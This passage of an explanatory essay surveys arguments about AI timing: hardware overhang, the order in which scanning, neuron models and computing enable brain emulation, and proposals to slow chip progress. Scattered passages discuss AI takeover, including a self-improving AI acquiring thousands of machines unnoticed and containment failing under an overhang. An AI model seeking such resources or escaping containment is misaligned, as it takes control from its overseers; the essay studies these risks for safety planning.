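The speed of chip progress matters in the same way. If computing power doubles every 18 months, 0.7 points a year is about one point per doubling. If doubling took three years instead and each doubling were just as dangerous, the overhang would add only 0.35 points a year, and waiting would again be very slightly safer.

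State risk could make it safer to build AI sooner, even without an overhang. This would happen if other dangers added more than 0.5 percentage points of risk a year, which would outweigh the benefit of preparation. Based on his model for GiveWell, Beckstead suggested that faster AI could easily reduce total risk in this way.

Assuming a constant 0.5 points a year also favors the case for hurrying if safety research is growing quickly. Bostrom thought in 2017 that the safety field was probably growing faster than the rest of AI, and that this might be a reason to prefer slower progress. If the amount of safety research done each year doubles every three years, about half of all the research will take place in the last three years before AI arrives, and bringing AI forward by three years would lose that half. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the same change would reduce the overhang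 to a quarter of its size. This calculation isn't enough to judge whether that is a good exchange, because it doesn't include how much protection the lost research or the smaller overhang would provide.

The case for speed is stronger for people who care mainly about those already alive. Bostrom noted that almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could greatly extend life, a year's delay would deny those people the chance to benefit. In the first calculation, the same delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by only 0.4 percentage points. On this view, hurrying may be worthwhile even without an overhang. But *Superintelligence 27* points out that the case for speed weakens once people alive today have a reasonable chance of living long enough to benefit anyway, since a catastrophe would take that chance away.

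### The argument after 2016

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", partly because AI arriving soon would probably face less of a "compute overhang". In *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader was puzzled by this, because developers had not yet bought nearly as much computing power as they could, so plenty would be available to AI that arrived very soon. Another reader took Altman to mean that if everyone stopped working on AI for ten years, computers would improve so much that the first advanced AI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* also warns that a moratorium on large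 training runs would enlarge the overhang. It argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, but acknowledges that waiting might still bring greater benefits than a slower takeoff.

In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares rejected the argument for building AI sooner to avoid an overhang. They thought intelligence probably has thresholds beyond which a small improvement has very large effects. Our ancestors went from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence gradually, but other animals still had no time to adapt to the result. An AI could cross a similar threshold even if it arrived early and needed much of the world's computing power. They also pointed out that Altman, after warning about an overhang, rushed to build far more computing hardware. A later comment on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's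 safety* adds that OpenAI secured computing deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025. This buildup is a good reason to doubt that fear of an overhang was guiding the company, though it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. Altman could reply that AI is limited by hardware, so developers will use the new chips for their next systems rather than leave them idle. But then there would be little overhang to prevent, and he would lose this reason for wanting AI soon.

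## Building brain emulations sooner: which of three technologies comes last

Emulating human brains is another way to get human-level software before computers become much more powerful than the software needs. It wouldn't require discovering how intelligence works, so funding might speed up emulation more reliably than AI. But emulation depends on three technologies: scanners, models of brain cells, and computers. If computers become good enough last, the first emulations will be slow and expensive, but if scanners or models do, cheap computers will already be available and the change could be abrupt.

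### Scanning, modeling and computing

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out the steps for emulating a brain in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap that followed a workshop in Oxford the year before. Researchers would preserve a brain, cut it into very thin slices and image each slice in enough detail to see the connections between neurons. Software would then trace the neurons from slice to slice, identify their types and estimate how they respond to signals. This requires good models of how each kind of brain cell behaves. Finally, a large computer would run the emulation along with a simulated body and surroundings. Simulating surroundings that convince all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second, a tiny fraction of what the brain itself would probably need.

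Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesized that none of this requires understanding the brain as a whole. Researchers would need a list of its parts and connections, and the rules by which each part changes from one moment to the next, but they would not need to know how the parts produce intelligence.

Nobody knew how much detail a model needs, and the computing requirements vary enormously with the answer.

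| What the model includes | Operations per second | Earliest year $1 million buys enough |
|---|---:|---:|
| Simple neurons that fire or stay silent | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical activity inside each neuron | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| Chemical reactions inside each neuron | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
| Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The earlier dates assume that computing becomes ten times cheaper every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers. The later dates assume 6.4 years, the figure for ordinary computers. People at the workshop generally expected that an emulation would have to simulate something like the electrical activity inside each neuron.

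### How the last technology shapes the transition

If computing comes last, people get a long warning. A mouse brain has about a thousandth as many synapses (connections between neurons) as a human brain, so by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates the same budget would buy a mouse emulation 11 to 19 years before a human one, and a macaque emulation three to five years before. The first human emulation might cost $1 billion, and the price would take another 11 to 19 years to fall to $1 million. Early emulations might also think slowly, since a project with a tenth of the computing power needed for normal speed could still run one at a tenth of that speed.

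If modeling comes last, researchers might finish the models fifteen years after $1 million could first buy enough computing power for one emulation. The same money would then buy enough for about 200 to 11,000 emulations. There would also be less warning, because once the models worked for simple animals, researchers could move quickly to complex ones, using small projects and fairly small computers.

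If scanning comes last because microscopes can't resolve enough detail, the solution might come as a sudden breakthrough. If they resolve enough detail but are too slow to image a whole brain, anyone with enough money can buy more microscopes, and emulation will arrive when a government or company decides to pay for it. Money can also at least partly overcome a shortage of computing power, but it helps less with gaps in neuroscience, where researchers may not know what to try.

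In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought the most likely obstacles were computing power and money for large scanning facilities, and that these obstacles would make the transition fairly gradual. But the computer industry was already spending heavily on better chips, while only a few researchers worked on problems such as automatically measuring the strength of synapses. If nobody paid for that work, the computers might be ready first.

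The three technologies also affect one another. Better models create demand for bigger computers, and better microscopes create demand for better image processing. A funder who tried to speed up only one might therefore speed up the others too, or find that slow progress in the others reduced interest in the one they had funded.

### Hanson's verdict

Hanson, who attended the Oxford workshop, explained which order he preferred in *Bad Emulation Advance*, a response to an IBM announcement in November 2009. IBM had simulated a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses, more of each than it said a cat's brain contains. Its supercomputer took 500 seconds to simulate five seconds of activity. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was spending at least $40 million on a chip that would imitate a mammalian brain.

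Hanson thought this was bad news. He wanted computing to come last because it improved steadily and many competing companies supplied it, so emulations would gradually become cheaper and take over jobs slowly. Scanning also improved fairly gradually, but it was a small industry that a surprise investment could transform. The first team to scan a person successfully might gain great power, and billions or even trillions of copies of that person might soon exist. By the time anyone scanned a hundredth person, copies of the first few might have filled most of the jobs.

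Hanson thought cell modeling was the worst of the three technologies to arrive last, because it depends on insights that nobody can predict. A sudden insight could give some teams large economic and military advantages and leave ordinary workers little time to adjust. DARPA's project seemed to focus more on computers than on cell models, so he complained that the agency was funding "exactly the wrong research".

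The IBM simulation may have been less of an advance than it sounded. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM’s Cat Brain Simulation as “Shameful and Unethical”* (2009) reported that Henry Markram, whose team in Switzerland had simulated a slice of rat brain, called IBM's claim a "mass deception of the public". Markram said the simulation did not reach the level of an ant's brain. If he was right, IBM had mainly shown how many simple model neurons a large computer could run. That would support Hanson's complaint, since it would mean computers were advancing while cell models were not.

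One of Hanson's readers asked why anyone would need a scan, since good enough models would let programmers start with a baby AI. But programmers would then have to know how a brain wires itself as it grows, and someone would have to raise and educate the baby AI. A scan of an adult brain would capture both the wiring and what the person had learned.

In December 2011, Hanson asked in *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* whether people should try to speed up emulation at all. He gave the most weight to two considerations. The first was that a richer and more capable civilization is less likely to die out in a disaster, and emulations would make civilization richer sooner and could survive a biological disaster especially well. The second, stronger consideration was that the transition itself would be dangerous, because civilization might collapse or one group might seize power. Hanson thought this danger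 was smallest if computing came last.

Hanson also considered the danger of an AI that improves itself and takes over the world. Some people wanted to delay emulation and most other AI research until they could prove in advance that such an AI was controllable. If no such proof is possible, someone will have to control the AI while it runs, and Hanson thought emulations would be better at this than humans because they could be much faster and more numerous. He gave neither argument much weight because he thought a sudden takeover by one machine was unlikely.

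Hanson favored speeding up cell modeling most and scanning less, and he weakly favored delaying computing for emulations. His conclusion depended partly on values, because he was confident that emulations would be numerous and have lives worth living, even if they earned only enough to survive. A commenter replied that the age of human-like emulations might last only a few years out of trillions. For someone who counts the welfare of everyone who will ever live, that age's effect on the later future would then matter far more than the welfare of the emulations.

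### Emulation as a way to avoid late AI

Sandberg had recommended the same two investments in 2010 to avoid AI arriving late and abruptly. In *Why early singularities are softer*, he suggested starting a transition led by emulations instead, while computing power still limited how many could run.

He added that this might fail in the same way as AI, because if researchers got stuck on the neuroscience, computers would keep improving and emulations would have a hardware overhang of their own. Sandberg had doubted that money could do much about the serial bottlenecks in AI research, and neuroscience may have similar ones. His proposal therefore works best if the remaining problems are mostly engineering problems, such as building faster microscopes.

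Studying the brain might also give AI researchers the insights they lacked. Sandberg thought this would be "a relatively good thing", since AI would then arrive early, with little spare hardware. People would still have to make the AI safe, which he expected to be harder than making emulations safe.

If computing comes last, better scanners and models won't make the first human emulation arrive sooner or change how many copies its developers can run, but they would give people more time to study animal emulations beforehand. If neuroscience comes last, progress there makes emulation arrive sooner and reduces the overhang, while money spent on scanners does neither unless it also helps neuroscience.

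### Sandberg's simulation of arrival dates

To estimate when emulation might arrive and which technology would be last, Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures. Each run works as follows:

1. The program picks a level of detail at random, usually close to the electrical activity inside neurons, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion.
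2. It fits an S-shaped curve to a random sample of past data on computer prices, so that progress eventually levels off. The curve gives the year when the budget first buys enough power to run one emulation at human speed.
3. Serious research on scanning begins at some point in the next thirty years. It typically takes about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten.
4. Neuroscience begins at the same time, but the time it takes is much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of thirty years.

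Emulation arrives when all three are ready:

T(emulation) = the latest of T(computing), T(scanning) and T(neuroscience)

In the model, emulation has a 50% chance of arriving by 2064, if it ever arrives. The middle half of the dates runs from 2053 to 2080, and 2.4% fall before 2040. Computing came last of the three technologies in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Sandberg also calculated the *overshoot*, the number of emulations that $1 million can run when the technology arrives. He chose this amount because an emulation at about that price is roughly competitive with a human worker. When computing comes last, the overshoot is between 0.001 and 1, because the project has spent its whole budget on one emulation. For example, a project that spent $1 billion could run a thousandth of an emulation for $1 million.

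When scanning or neuroscience comes last, the overshoot can be very large. It was below 1,000 in the most tightly clustered half of the results, but a quarter of the results reached at least several billion and a tenth reached at least 10¹⁶. In the most extreme cases, the brain was unexpectedly easy to emulate and the breakthrough came after decades of progress in chips. Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take these cases.

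Electricity might slow the transition when computing comes last. Most of the simulated emulations used far more power than a human brain, and some used more than the world's current electricity production. When the breakthrough came late, computers were so efficient that each emulation needed very little power, which removed another limit on the number of copies.

Scanning or neuroscience tended to be the last technology ready when emulation arrived earlier, and computing tended to be last in the later arrivals. So an early emulation isn't necessarily a gradual one. Sandberg argued in 2010 that the sooner researchers finish the models, the fewer spare computers there are. This holds if the brain's computing needs and the trend in computing are fixed. But emulation may also come early because brains turn out to need little computing power, and then there could still be a large hardware overshoot.

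### The floor on computing costs

An earlier version of the model had a median date of 2059, with the middle half of the dates between 2047 and 2074. Hanson welcomed the attempt but objected to the S-shaped curves, which made the cost of computing fall to a floor by about 2040 and stay there. The money available for an emulation project also never grew, so in many runs emulation remained unaffordable for good. Hanson could believe that progress in chips would slow down, but he found it very implausible that it would stop while artificial computing still cost far more than growing a biological brain.

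In Sandberg's later version, computers never became good enough in 51% of the runs with the older price data and 20% of those with the newer data. He acknowledged that physical limits needn't imply a minimum price, since a very rich civilization could afford enormous amounts of computing. He also tried a curve with no minimum price.

| Computing trend | Median arrival | Middle half of dates | Usually last |
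|---|---:|---:|---|
| Older data, with a floor | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Newer data, with a floor | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Computing (56%) |
| Newer data, no floor | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Computing |

Removing the floor delayed emulation by about fifty years, though one might expect it to bring emulation sooner. The new curve assumed a constant rate of growth, so it followed the slow long-run trend and did not reflect the faster progress since 2000. Computing power could now eventually reach any level, but it took much longer. Overshoots were generally mild because computing was nearly always the last of the three technologies to arrive.

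The policy advice therefore depends on the choice of curve. With the older data, work on neuroscience would often bring emulation forward and shrink the overhang, but there would be little overhang to shrink with no floor and slow growth. Sandberg warned readers to take the predictions "with a great deal of salt" because they mostly combine his own guesses. That warning applies to the shares for each technology as much as to the dates.

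### Theft and openness

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They suggested, with less confidence, that people should scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because emulations of more people could then start at once. For example, if a thousand volunteers had already been scanned when the models began to work, a thousand different people could enter the new economy together. That would reduce Hanson's worry about trillions of copies of one person.

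However, this puts modeling after scanning. That order does no harm if computers are still too slow at that point, but if they are already cheap, it produces the sudden breakthrough in modeling that Hanson feared most.

Eckersley and Sandberg thought the danger also depended heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their processors, each group can run only as many emulations as it can pay for. But if processors are easy to hijack, a group with one working emulation might run copies on other people's machines around the world, which would be more likely to upset the balance of power between countries.

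Eckersley and Sandberg's advice about openness was also conditional. If the computers that run emulations can be made secure, publishing the technology should make it safer, presumably because no group could get far ahead in secret. If computers are hopelessly insecure, publication might help thieves and attackers. They leaned toward the first view and tentatively recommended developing emulation through open science and open-source software.

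### Bostrom's doubts

Bostrom was less enthusiastic about promoting emulation. *Superintelligence 27* summarizes his 2014 discussion of three reasons to think emulations would be safer than AI. One is that people already know how human minds perform. He replied that people know much less about how a modified emulation would behave, and that programmers can design an AI to be easy to understand.

Another argument is that emulations would inherit human values. But an emulation might be good enough to do useful work before it was accurate enough to preserve the original person's values, and humans are often not very nice. A member of the reading group suggested learning from elephants, which are intelligent but don't hunt or make war, and another member replied that elephants kill hundreds of people a year.

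The last reason is that emulations might bring a slower takeoff, either because they need a lot of hardware or because they would be faster and more numerous than humans without being much cleverer. Bostrom wasn't sure it would be slower, and worried that a slow takeoff would leave several competing powers. The reading group's guide adds that progress in emulation might be unusually abrupt. For instance, a brain model that almost works could be worth very little, while a slightly better one could do a person's job.

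Bostrom worried more about what researchers might build on the way to brain emulation. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014), he predicted that emulation research would first produce neuromorphic AI, whose programmers might successfully combine principles borrowed from the brain without understanding why they work. He compared this to passing an exam by copying a classmate's answers. He preferred AI built from mathematical principles, because its developers would be more likely to understand what they were doing.

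Bostrom and Sandberg disagreed about what makes early AI dangerous. Sandberg thought an AI inspired by brain research would be fairly good news because it would arrive before a large overhang, while Bostrom thought it would be bad news because nobody would understand it well. Their 2008 roadmap had listed brain-inspired AI among the useful by-products of emulation research.

Even a successful emulation program might only postpone the danger, because people or emulations would probably go on to build superhuman AI. The world would then have to survive two transitions, though Bostrom thought that having emulations first could make the second one safer. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so the AI would have less of an advantage over them. The group that led in emulation might also be far enough ahead to develop AI without much interference from rivals.

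Suppose that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. If the emulation transition carries an 8% risk and makes the later AI transition only 12% risky, the total is

1 − (0.92 × 0.88) ≈ 19%

so emulation helps slightly. If the later risk falls only to 15%, the total is about 22%, and emulation makes things worse. Now add Bostrom's worry about spillover. If neuromorphic AI carries a 30% risk, then in the favorable case, promoting emulation is worthwhile only if the chance of getting neuromorphic AI instead is below about 9%. These numbers are invented, but they show how easily spillover can cancel a modest gain in safety.

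According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thought emulation probably reduced the risk of the first transition, but found the overall effect unclear once he included a second. He considered promotion more attractive to people who:

- doubt that humans can solve the problem of controlling AI
- worry less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world of competing powers
- expect emulation and AI to become possible at about the same time
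- want superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late

The timing condition matters because a push for emulation can change whether it comes first only if the expected arrival dates are close. Researchers at the Singularity Institute and a few others discussed the question for more than ten hours and tentatively concluded that nobody should speed emulation up.

### Emulation today

AI has since advanced much faster than emulation. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. The roadmap's neuron count for a human brain is roughly 700,000 times as high.

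A wiring diagram is also only part of an emulation. Scientists had mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* by 1986, but in 2008 they still lacked detailed measurements of the neurons' electrical behavior, according to Sandberg and Bostrom. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that a workable emulation must also model some non-neuronal cells and the chemical systems that modulate how neurons behave.

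Computing may already be ahead of scanning and modeling. If the computers that trained Grok 4 averaged about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, then by the roadmap's estimates they could run sixty human emulations made of simple neurons. If the model must include the electrical activity inside each neuron, they would have less than a hundredth of the computing power needed for one emulation. The comparison is generous to the computers, since AI chips gain much of their speed from low-precision arithmetic that may not suit a brain model. But if simple neurons are enough, emulation already has a hardware overhang and is held back by scanning and modeling, the technologies Hanson wanted to speed up.

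Some people still want to develop brain emulations sooner. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* is a debate about a plan proposed by davidad, who thinks it might produce human emulations before 2040 with unlimited funding. The usual ways to make AI safer are to slow its progress or make safety researchers more productive. With emulations, people could run emulated safety researchers at faster speeds.

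At the current pace, human-level AI will probably arrive well before such a plan could succeed. Emulations could then help with the transition to AI only if governments paused AI development for long enough and the emulations made AI much safer once they existed. A project that solved only half the problems might do harm, because it could give AI developers useful ideas without producing any emulations to help control the AI. Bostrom's worry about spillover therefore still applies, though it may be weaker than in 2014 because developers have built very capable AI with architectures that differ greatly from the brain's.

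Sandberg and Bostrom suggested in 2008 that powerful AI might greatly speed up neuroscience, which could also bring emulation sooner. But those emulations would come after powerful AI, too late to be the gentler first transition that Sandberg had proposed.

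## Speeding up or slowing down computer hardware

Faster computers would help people run emulations as well as AI, so the speed of hardware progress matters whichever comes first. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether faster hardware progress is desirable. He answered mainly from what he called the *impersonal* standpoint, which gives people who might live in the future the same weight as people alive today. From that standpoint, he tentatively concluded that faster progress is bad.

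### Bostrom's list of effects

Faster computers make AI easier to build, so it arrives sooner. People then have less time to solve the *control problem* (how to keep a superintelligence from harming its makers), and civilization has less time to mature. Bostrom thought earlier AI might still be better if the state risk from other dangers were very high, because superintelligence would remove many of those dangers.

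Better hardware also reduces the skill programmers need and encourages brute-force methods. A *genetic algorithm*, for example, makes many variations of a program, tests them, keeps the best and repeats. With enough computing power, it might produce a working AI that nobody understands. Bostrom worried that such methods would lead to messier designs that are harder to control. The AI of the 2020s partly fits this description, because developers train huge networks on enormous amounts of data and only partly understand how they work.

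The next effect of faster hardware progress is a larger hardware overhang. According to Bostrom, when chips improve quickly, programmers spend less time working with computers of any given power before better ones replace them. They are then less likely to find the right program while computers are only just powerful enough to run it.

To see how strong this effect might be, suppose programmers have a 10% chance each year of finding the program once computers can run it. The first row of this table gives the chance that they find it only after computing power has grown another thousandfold. In the second row, better hardware makes the search easier, so the yearly chance rises by five percentage points each time computing power doubles.

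| Yearly chance of finding the program | Power doubles every two years | Power doubles every year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stays at 10% | 12% | 35% |
| Starts at 10% and rises with hardware | under 0.1% | about 2% |

Faster chips make a thousandfold overhang more likely in both rows, as Bostrom argued. But the overhang is much less likely in the second row, where hardware can make up for missing insight. Two of Bostrom's worries therefore work against each other, because the more brute force helps, the sooner AI arrives and the less spare computing power is available to it.

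Bostrom thought an overhang would make the transition more dangerous by giving people less time to respond. It would also make an AI harder to contain. If an AI needs 10¹⁹ operations per second to improve itself quickly and an ordinary machine performs 10¹⁵, it has to get 10,000 machines, and somebody may notice. If each machine performs 10¹⁸, it needs only ten.

Cheap computing power would also help small projects compete with large ones. Bostrom considered this a danger if large projects are more likely to solve the control problem and to have acceptable goals. But a dictator could also run a large project. Small projects have not caught up in the 2020s, because the leading companies increased their spending on computers much faster than computers became cheaper.

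On the other hand, a faster takeoff makes a singleton more likely. Bostrom thought this might be worth a more dangerous transition if competing powers would cope very badly with the world afterward. Hardware also has indirect benefits. Cheap personal computers made the internet possible, and the internet helped people study the control problem. Bostrom remarked that he might not have written his book without it. But he thought computers were already good enough for most tools that help people communicate and deliberate, so faster chips might add little.

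He said that very large risks from other sources, or from a lack of coordination after the transition, could reverse his conclusion. He also doubted that anyone could do much about the pace of chip progress, and advised people to work on other things. He still thought it useful to know whether faster progress is good or bad, since someone might later find a way to influence it, or find that it is correlated with something easier to change.

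### Why people alive today might want faster chips

Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion from a *person-affecting* standpoint, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. Superintelligence might greatly extend their lives, and he thought their greater chance of living to see it probably outweighed any extra danger from faster hardware.

For example, suppose superintelligence is due in thirty years, when 75% of the people alive today will still be living, and has an 80% chance of going well. On average, 60% of today's people will benefit. If faster chips bring it forward by five years, 80% will still be living. The chance of success could then fall to 75% before today's people were worse off on average. (The real limit would be lower, because a catastrophe would also take away the ordinary years they had left.)

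Someone who counts future generations equally would need a much stronger reason to accept those five points of risk. A catastrophe would prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, while a five-year delay would harm those people very little.

### Amodei's two objections

Kenzi Amodei agreed that people probably shouldn't celebrate faster hardware, but according to *Superintelligence 27*, she doubted two of Bostrom's reasons. One was his low estimate of state risk. She argued that the Great Filter, the unknown obstacle that keeps civilizations from spreading visibly through space, suggests that dangers other than AI may be larger than they look.

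A controversial way of reasoning from our own existence strengthens the argument. Suppose that in one kind of universe, one planet in a million produces a civilization like ours, and all of these civilizations spread through space. In another kind, one planet in a thousand does, but only one in a thousand of these civilizations survives to spread. The sky looks equally empty in both, but the second has a thousand times as many civilizations at our stage. If we should expect to find ourselves where observers like us are common, we are probably in the second kind, where civilizations like ours rarely survive to spread.

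One reader objected that this calculation becomes unreliable if we might be living in a computer simulation. Another accepted most of it but wanted to speed up the development of self-copying space robots instead of chips. This second reader argued that nobody can tell which technology leads to quiet extinction, but that a civilization that has sent such robots to the stars has already got past the filter.

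Even if Amodei is right about the other dangers, they may not be a reason to speed up chips. The same argument implies that AI is harder to build than people think, since otherwise other civilizations would have built it and some of their AIs would have spread. If the software is the hard part, faster chips would do little to bring AI forward, and the long wait would produce a larger overhang.

Amodei also objected to Bostrom's suggestion that computers were already good enough. He argued that people in the nineteenth century probably thought they had plenty of machines, and people in the 1960s may have thought they had plenty of computing power. If a trend has kept bringing benefits that nobody predicted, it is hard to know that they have run out.

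Language models are evidence for this objection. They can help people research and discuss difficult questions, and developers could not have trained today's models on the hardware of 2014. But these models are also the technology Bostrom was worried about.

### Hardware in place of software

How well hardware can replace software affects nearly everything on Bostrom's list. Katja Grace, who wrote the reading group's guides, illustrated this with hypothetical *indifference curves*, a tool from economics, for the board game Go. Each curve joins all the combinations of hardware and software that would play equally well, from a clever program on a small computer to a crude one on an enormous computer.

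If the hardware needed for human-level AI falls along a smooth curve as researchers' understanding improves, there is no hardware overhang when AI arrives. Developers achieve human-level AI as soon as their computers are powerful enough for the programs they have, so the ratio of available to required computing power is 1 however fast chips improve. An overhang requires a sudden drop in the curve, where no affordable amount of hardware is enough until researchers reach some level of understanding, after which much less will do.

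Faster chips could still make the takeoff faster even if progress follows a smooth curve, because AI would arrive with cruder software. Suppose human-level AI requires a thousandfold combined improvement in hardware and software, such as hardware ten times better and software a hundred times better. Suppose also that software doubles in efficiency every two years, and that the best possible software is a thousand times as efficient as today's.

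| | Chips double every two years | Chips double every year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Time until human-level AI | 10 years | 6.6 years |
| Improvement in hardware by then | 32 times | 100 times |
| Improvement in software by then | 32 times | 10 times |
| Software improvement still possible | about 30 times | 100 times |

With faster chips, AI arrives more than three years sooner and its software can still improve a hundredfold. After those improvements, the machines that ran the first copy could run a hundred copies instead of about thirty. Faster chips therefore leave less time to prepare and more room for rapid improvement. Neither column starts with spare computers, so this supports Bostrom's conclusion without relying on a hardware overhang, but it assumes that software has an upper limit and that developers can approach it quickly.

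### Slowing chips on purpose

Slowing down hardware progress might help if speeding it up is harmful. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg's list of ways to prepare for a late breakthrough in AI ends with "perhaps even deliberate slowing of Moore's law", though he doubted that anyone would want this.

This example uses dates to show the attraction. New ideas make AI software possible in 2060, however fast chips improve. If chips improve at the normal pace, a typical project can afford enough computing power for that software in 2030 and for a brain emulation in 2042. The second column shows the dates if chips improve half as fast from 2012.

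| | Power doubles every 18 months | Power doubles every three years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Enough computing power for AI | 2030 | 2048 |
| Enough computing power for emulation | 2042 | 2072 |
| AI software ready | 2060 | 2060 |
| Overhang when the AI software is ready | about 1,000,000 | 16 |

Slower chips reduce the overhang from a million to sixteen without changing how many years people have to prepare. Speeding up AI software would also shrink the overhang, but it would leave people fewer years to prepare. If AI were limited by hardware instead, slower chips would delay it and leave little or no overhang. So for someone who fears an abrupt transition, slowing chips looks better than speeding up software whether or not software is the bottleneck. However, slowing chips would hurt everyone who uses computers, could add state risk if it delayed AI, and would require getting governments to agree,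 which would be difficult.

Anthony Berglas proposed a moratorium on faster computers. *Slowing Moore's Law* quotes his argument that a small team of programmers anywhere might complete an AI, whereas making powerful chips takes large investments and many kinds of specialists. He argued that governments could therefore deprive AI of computing power, much as they restrict the fuel for nuclear weapons.

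Freezing chips at their current speed would stop computing power from becoming cheaper, but it would not remove any existing overhang. Berglas believed that machines as powerful as the brain were very close. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, he therefore also wanted to make new processors weaker and destroy existing ones. He later told them he no longer thought anyone could effectively restrict hardware.

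Sotala and Yampolskiy also rejected this kind of proposal, because they knew of no case where people had permanently given up such a useful, general technology. People who favored giving up technologies often cited China, which abandoned its great sea voyages in the fifteenth century, and Japan, which suppressed firearms in the 1600s. Both countries later reversed course, but their examples show that a government can hold back a technology for a long time, which might be enough for someone who only wants time to make AI safe.

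Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, considered the wider question of whether regulation could slow AI. Many believers in the singularity thought regulation would fail because countries compete, and some compared it to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's summary of the report, the prospect of AI might be so destabilizing that world leaders would cooperate more than usual, and early AI could help them detect cheating by analyzing surveillance data.

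Shulman (2011) gave more weight to the obstacles in an abstract on arms races. A small lead in research might bring an enormous military advantage, so countries might pursue even very dangerous research to get ahead. Treaties would also be harder to verify and enforce than those on nuclear weapons. Verification could be easier for chips, because a chip factory is much harder to hide than a research team's program.

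### Branwen and the chip industry

Branwen's *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012) discusses how regulation could slow progress in computer chips. The aim was to affect whether brain emulation or designed AI comes first, and Branwen didn't present it as a way to reduce an overhang. Emulation would need a great deal of computing power, while designed AI might need much less if people found efficient algorithms. Slower progress in chips would therefore make it less likely that emulation comes first. In the example with dates above, emulation could come 18 years before AI at the normal pace, but would come 12 years after it if chips improved half as fast.

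Branwen noted that many people considered emulations untrustworthy and dangerous, but that others disagreed. Hanson was one of them, but he still weakly favored slower computing because he wanted emulations to enter the economy gradually.

Most of the essay concerns economics. Fewer than fourteen companies made most of the world's chips, and many famous chip companies only designed them. Twenty companies could make older chips with features of about 130 nanometers, but only five could make chips with features of about 22 nanometers. A factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expected one of its next factories to cost $26 billion, about as much as the Manhattan Project after adjusting for inflation.

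Branwen argued that regulation would still achieve its aim if it pushed companies into building smaller factories in more places. Large factories have huge economies of scale, and manufacturers get better at making chips as they make more of them, so small factories would produce more expensive chips and improve them more slowly. Moving to a country with low wages would save little, because labor accounted for less than 10% of costs in the newer American factories. A modern factory would also be hard to run in secret, since one used between 55 and 65 megawatts of electricity.

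Branwen pointed out that nobody had seriously tried to stop Moore's law. For sixty years governments had subsidized chip research, and the main producing countries had avoided major wars on their own territory. The long history of Moore's law therefore shows that progress continues when governments help it, but provides little evidence about what would happen if they opposed it. Regulators could start by withdrawing the subsidies.

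The effect of restrictions would depend heavily on whether they raised prices once or slowed progress permanently. One reader thought that many customers would pay ten times as much for computers, so the industry could survive expensive restrictions. Branwen replied that such an increase would be catastrophic for data centers. But if computing power otherwise doubled every 18 months, a tenfold price increase would set buyers back only about five years, while a slower rate of improvement would set them back further every year.

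Branwen also looked for evidence on whether an industry catches up after an interruption. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives. Before then, the price of storage had halved about once a year. One reader saw no reason why prices in 2013 should be above the old trend, since research had continued. Branwen predicted that prices would resume halving from their new, higher level, so that a dollar would buy about 79 gigabytes in August 2014, but it bought only 33.

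This suggests that a temporary restriction might set chips back for years. However, hard-drive makers also merged until only three remained, which reduced competition, and their technology may have been getting harder to improve anyway.

### Whether governments would agree, and at what cost

Branwen compared the problem to the spread of nuclear weapons. In the 1940s, many people expected almost every country that wanted nuclear weapons to get them, but by Branwen's count only eight had them in 2012. Continuing Moore's law would be harder than acquiring a first bomb, because a country would have to keep improving on the best technology in the world.

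A reader thought the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons was a poor comparison for an agreement to stop improving chips. The treaty let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them, so they had good reason to enforce it. A chip agreement would hurt every country that signed it, including those that only buy computers, so it would be more like an agreement to cut carbon emissions. The leading chip-making countries might never sign, and if they did, any other country able to make advanced chips could gain by continuing to improve them. Branwen answered that a country without foreign suppliers might need decades to catch up, and that much of the benefit from better chips would go to customers in other countries.

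The reader's objection is more convincing about motives, while Branwen's is more convincing about ability. Together, they suggest that an agreement might work if the few countries with advanced factories wanted one, because other countries would struggle to replace those factories. Neither objection gives a reason to think those few countries would want an agreement.

Branwen also doubted that China, which was spending heavily to build its own chip industry, would agree to regulation. The architect of one Chinese processor expected to match Intel by about 2031, and Branwen expected chip companies to become rich enough to resist regulation. Branwen thought China's government depended on economic growth, distrusted international agreements and felt entitled to develop as Western countries had. Branwen expected some of these attitudes to change by 2040 but still considered China's agreement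 a remote possibility.

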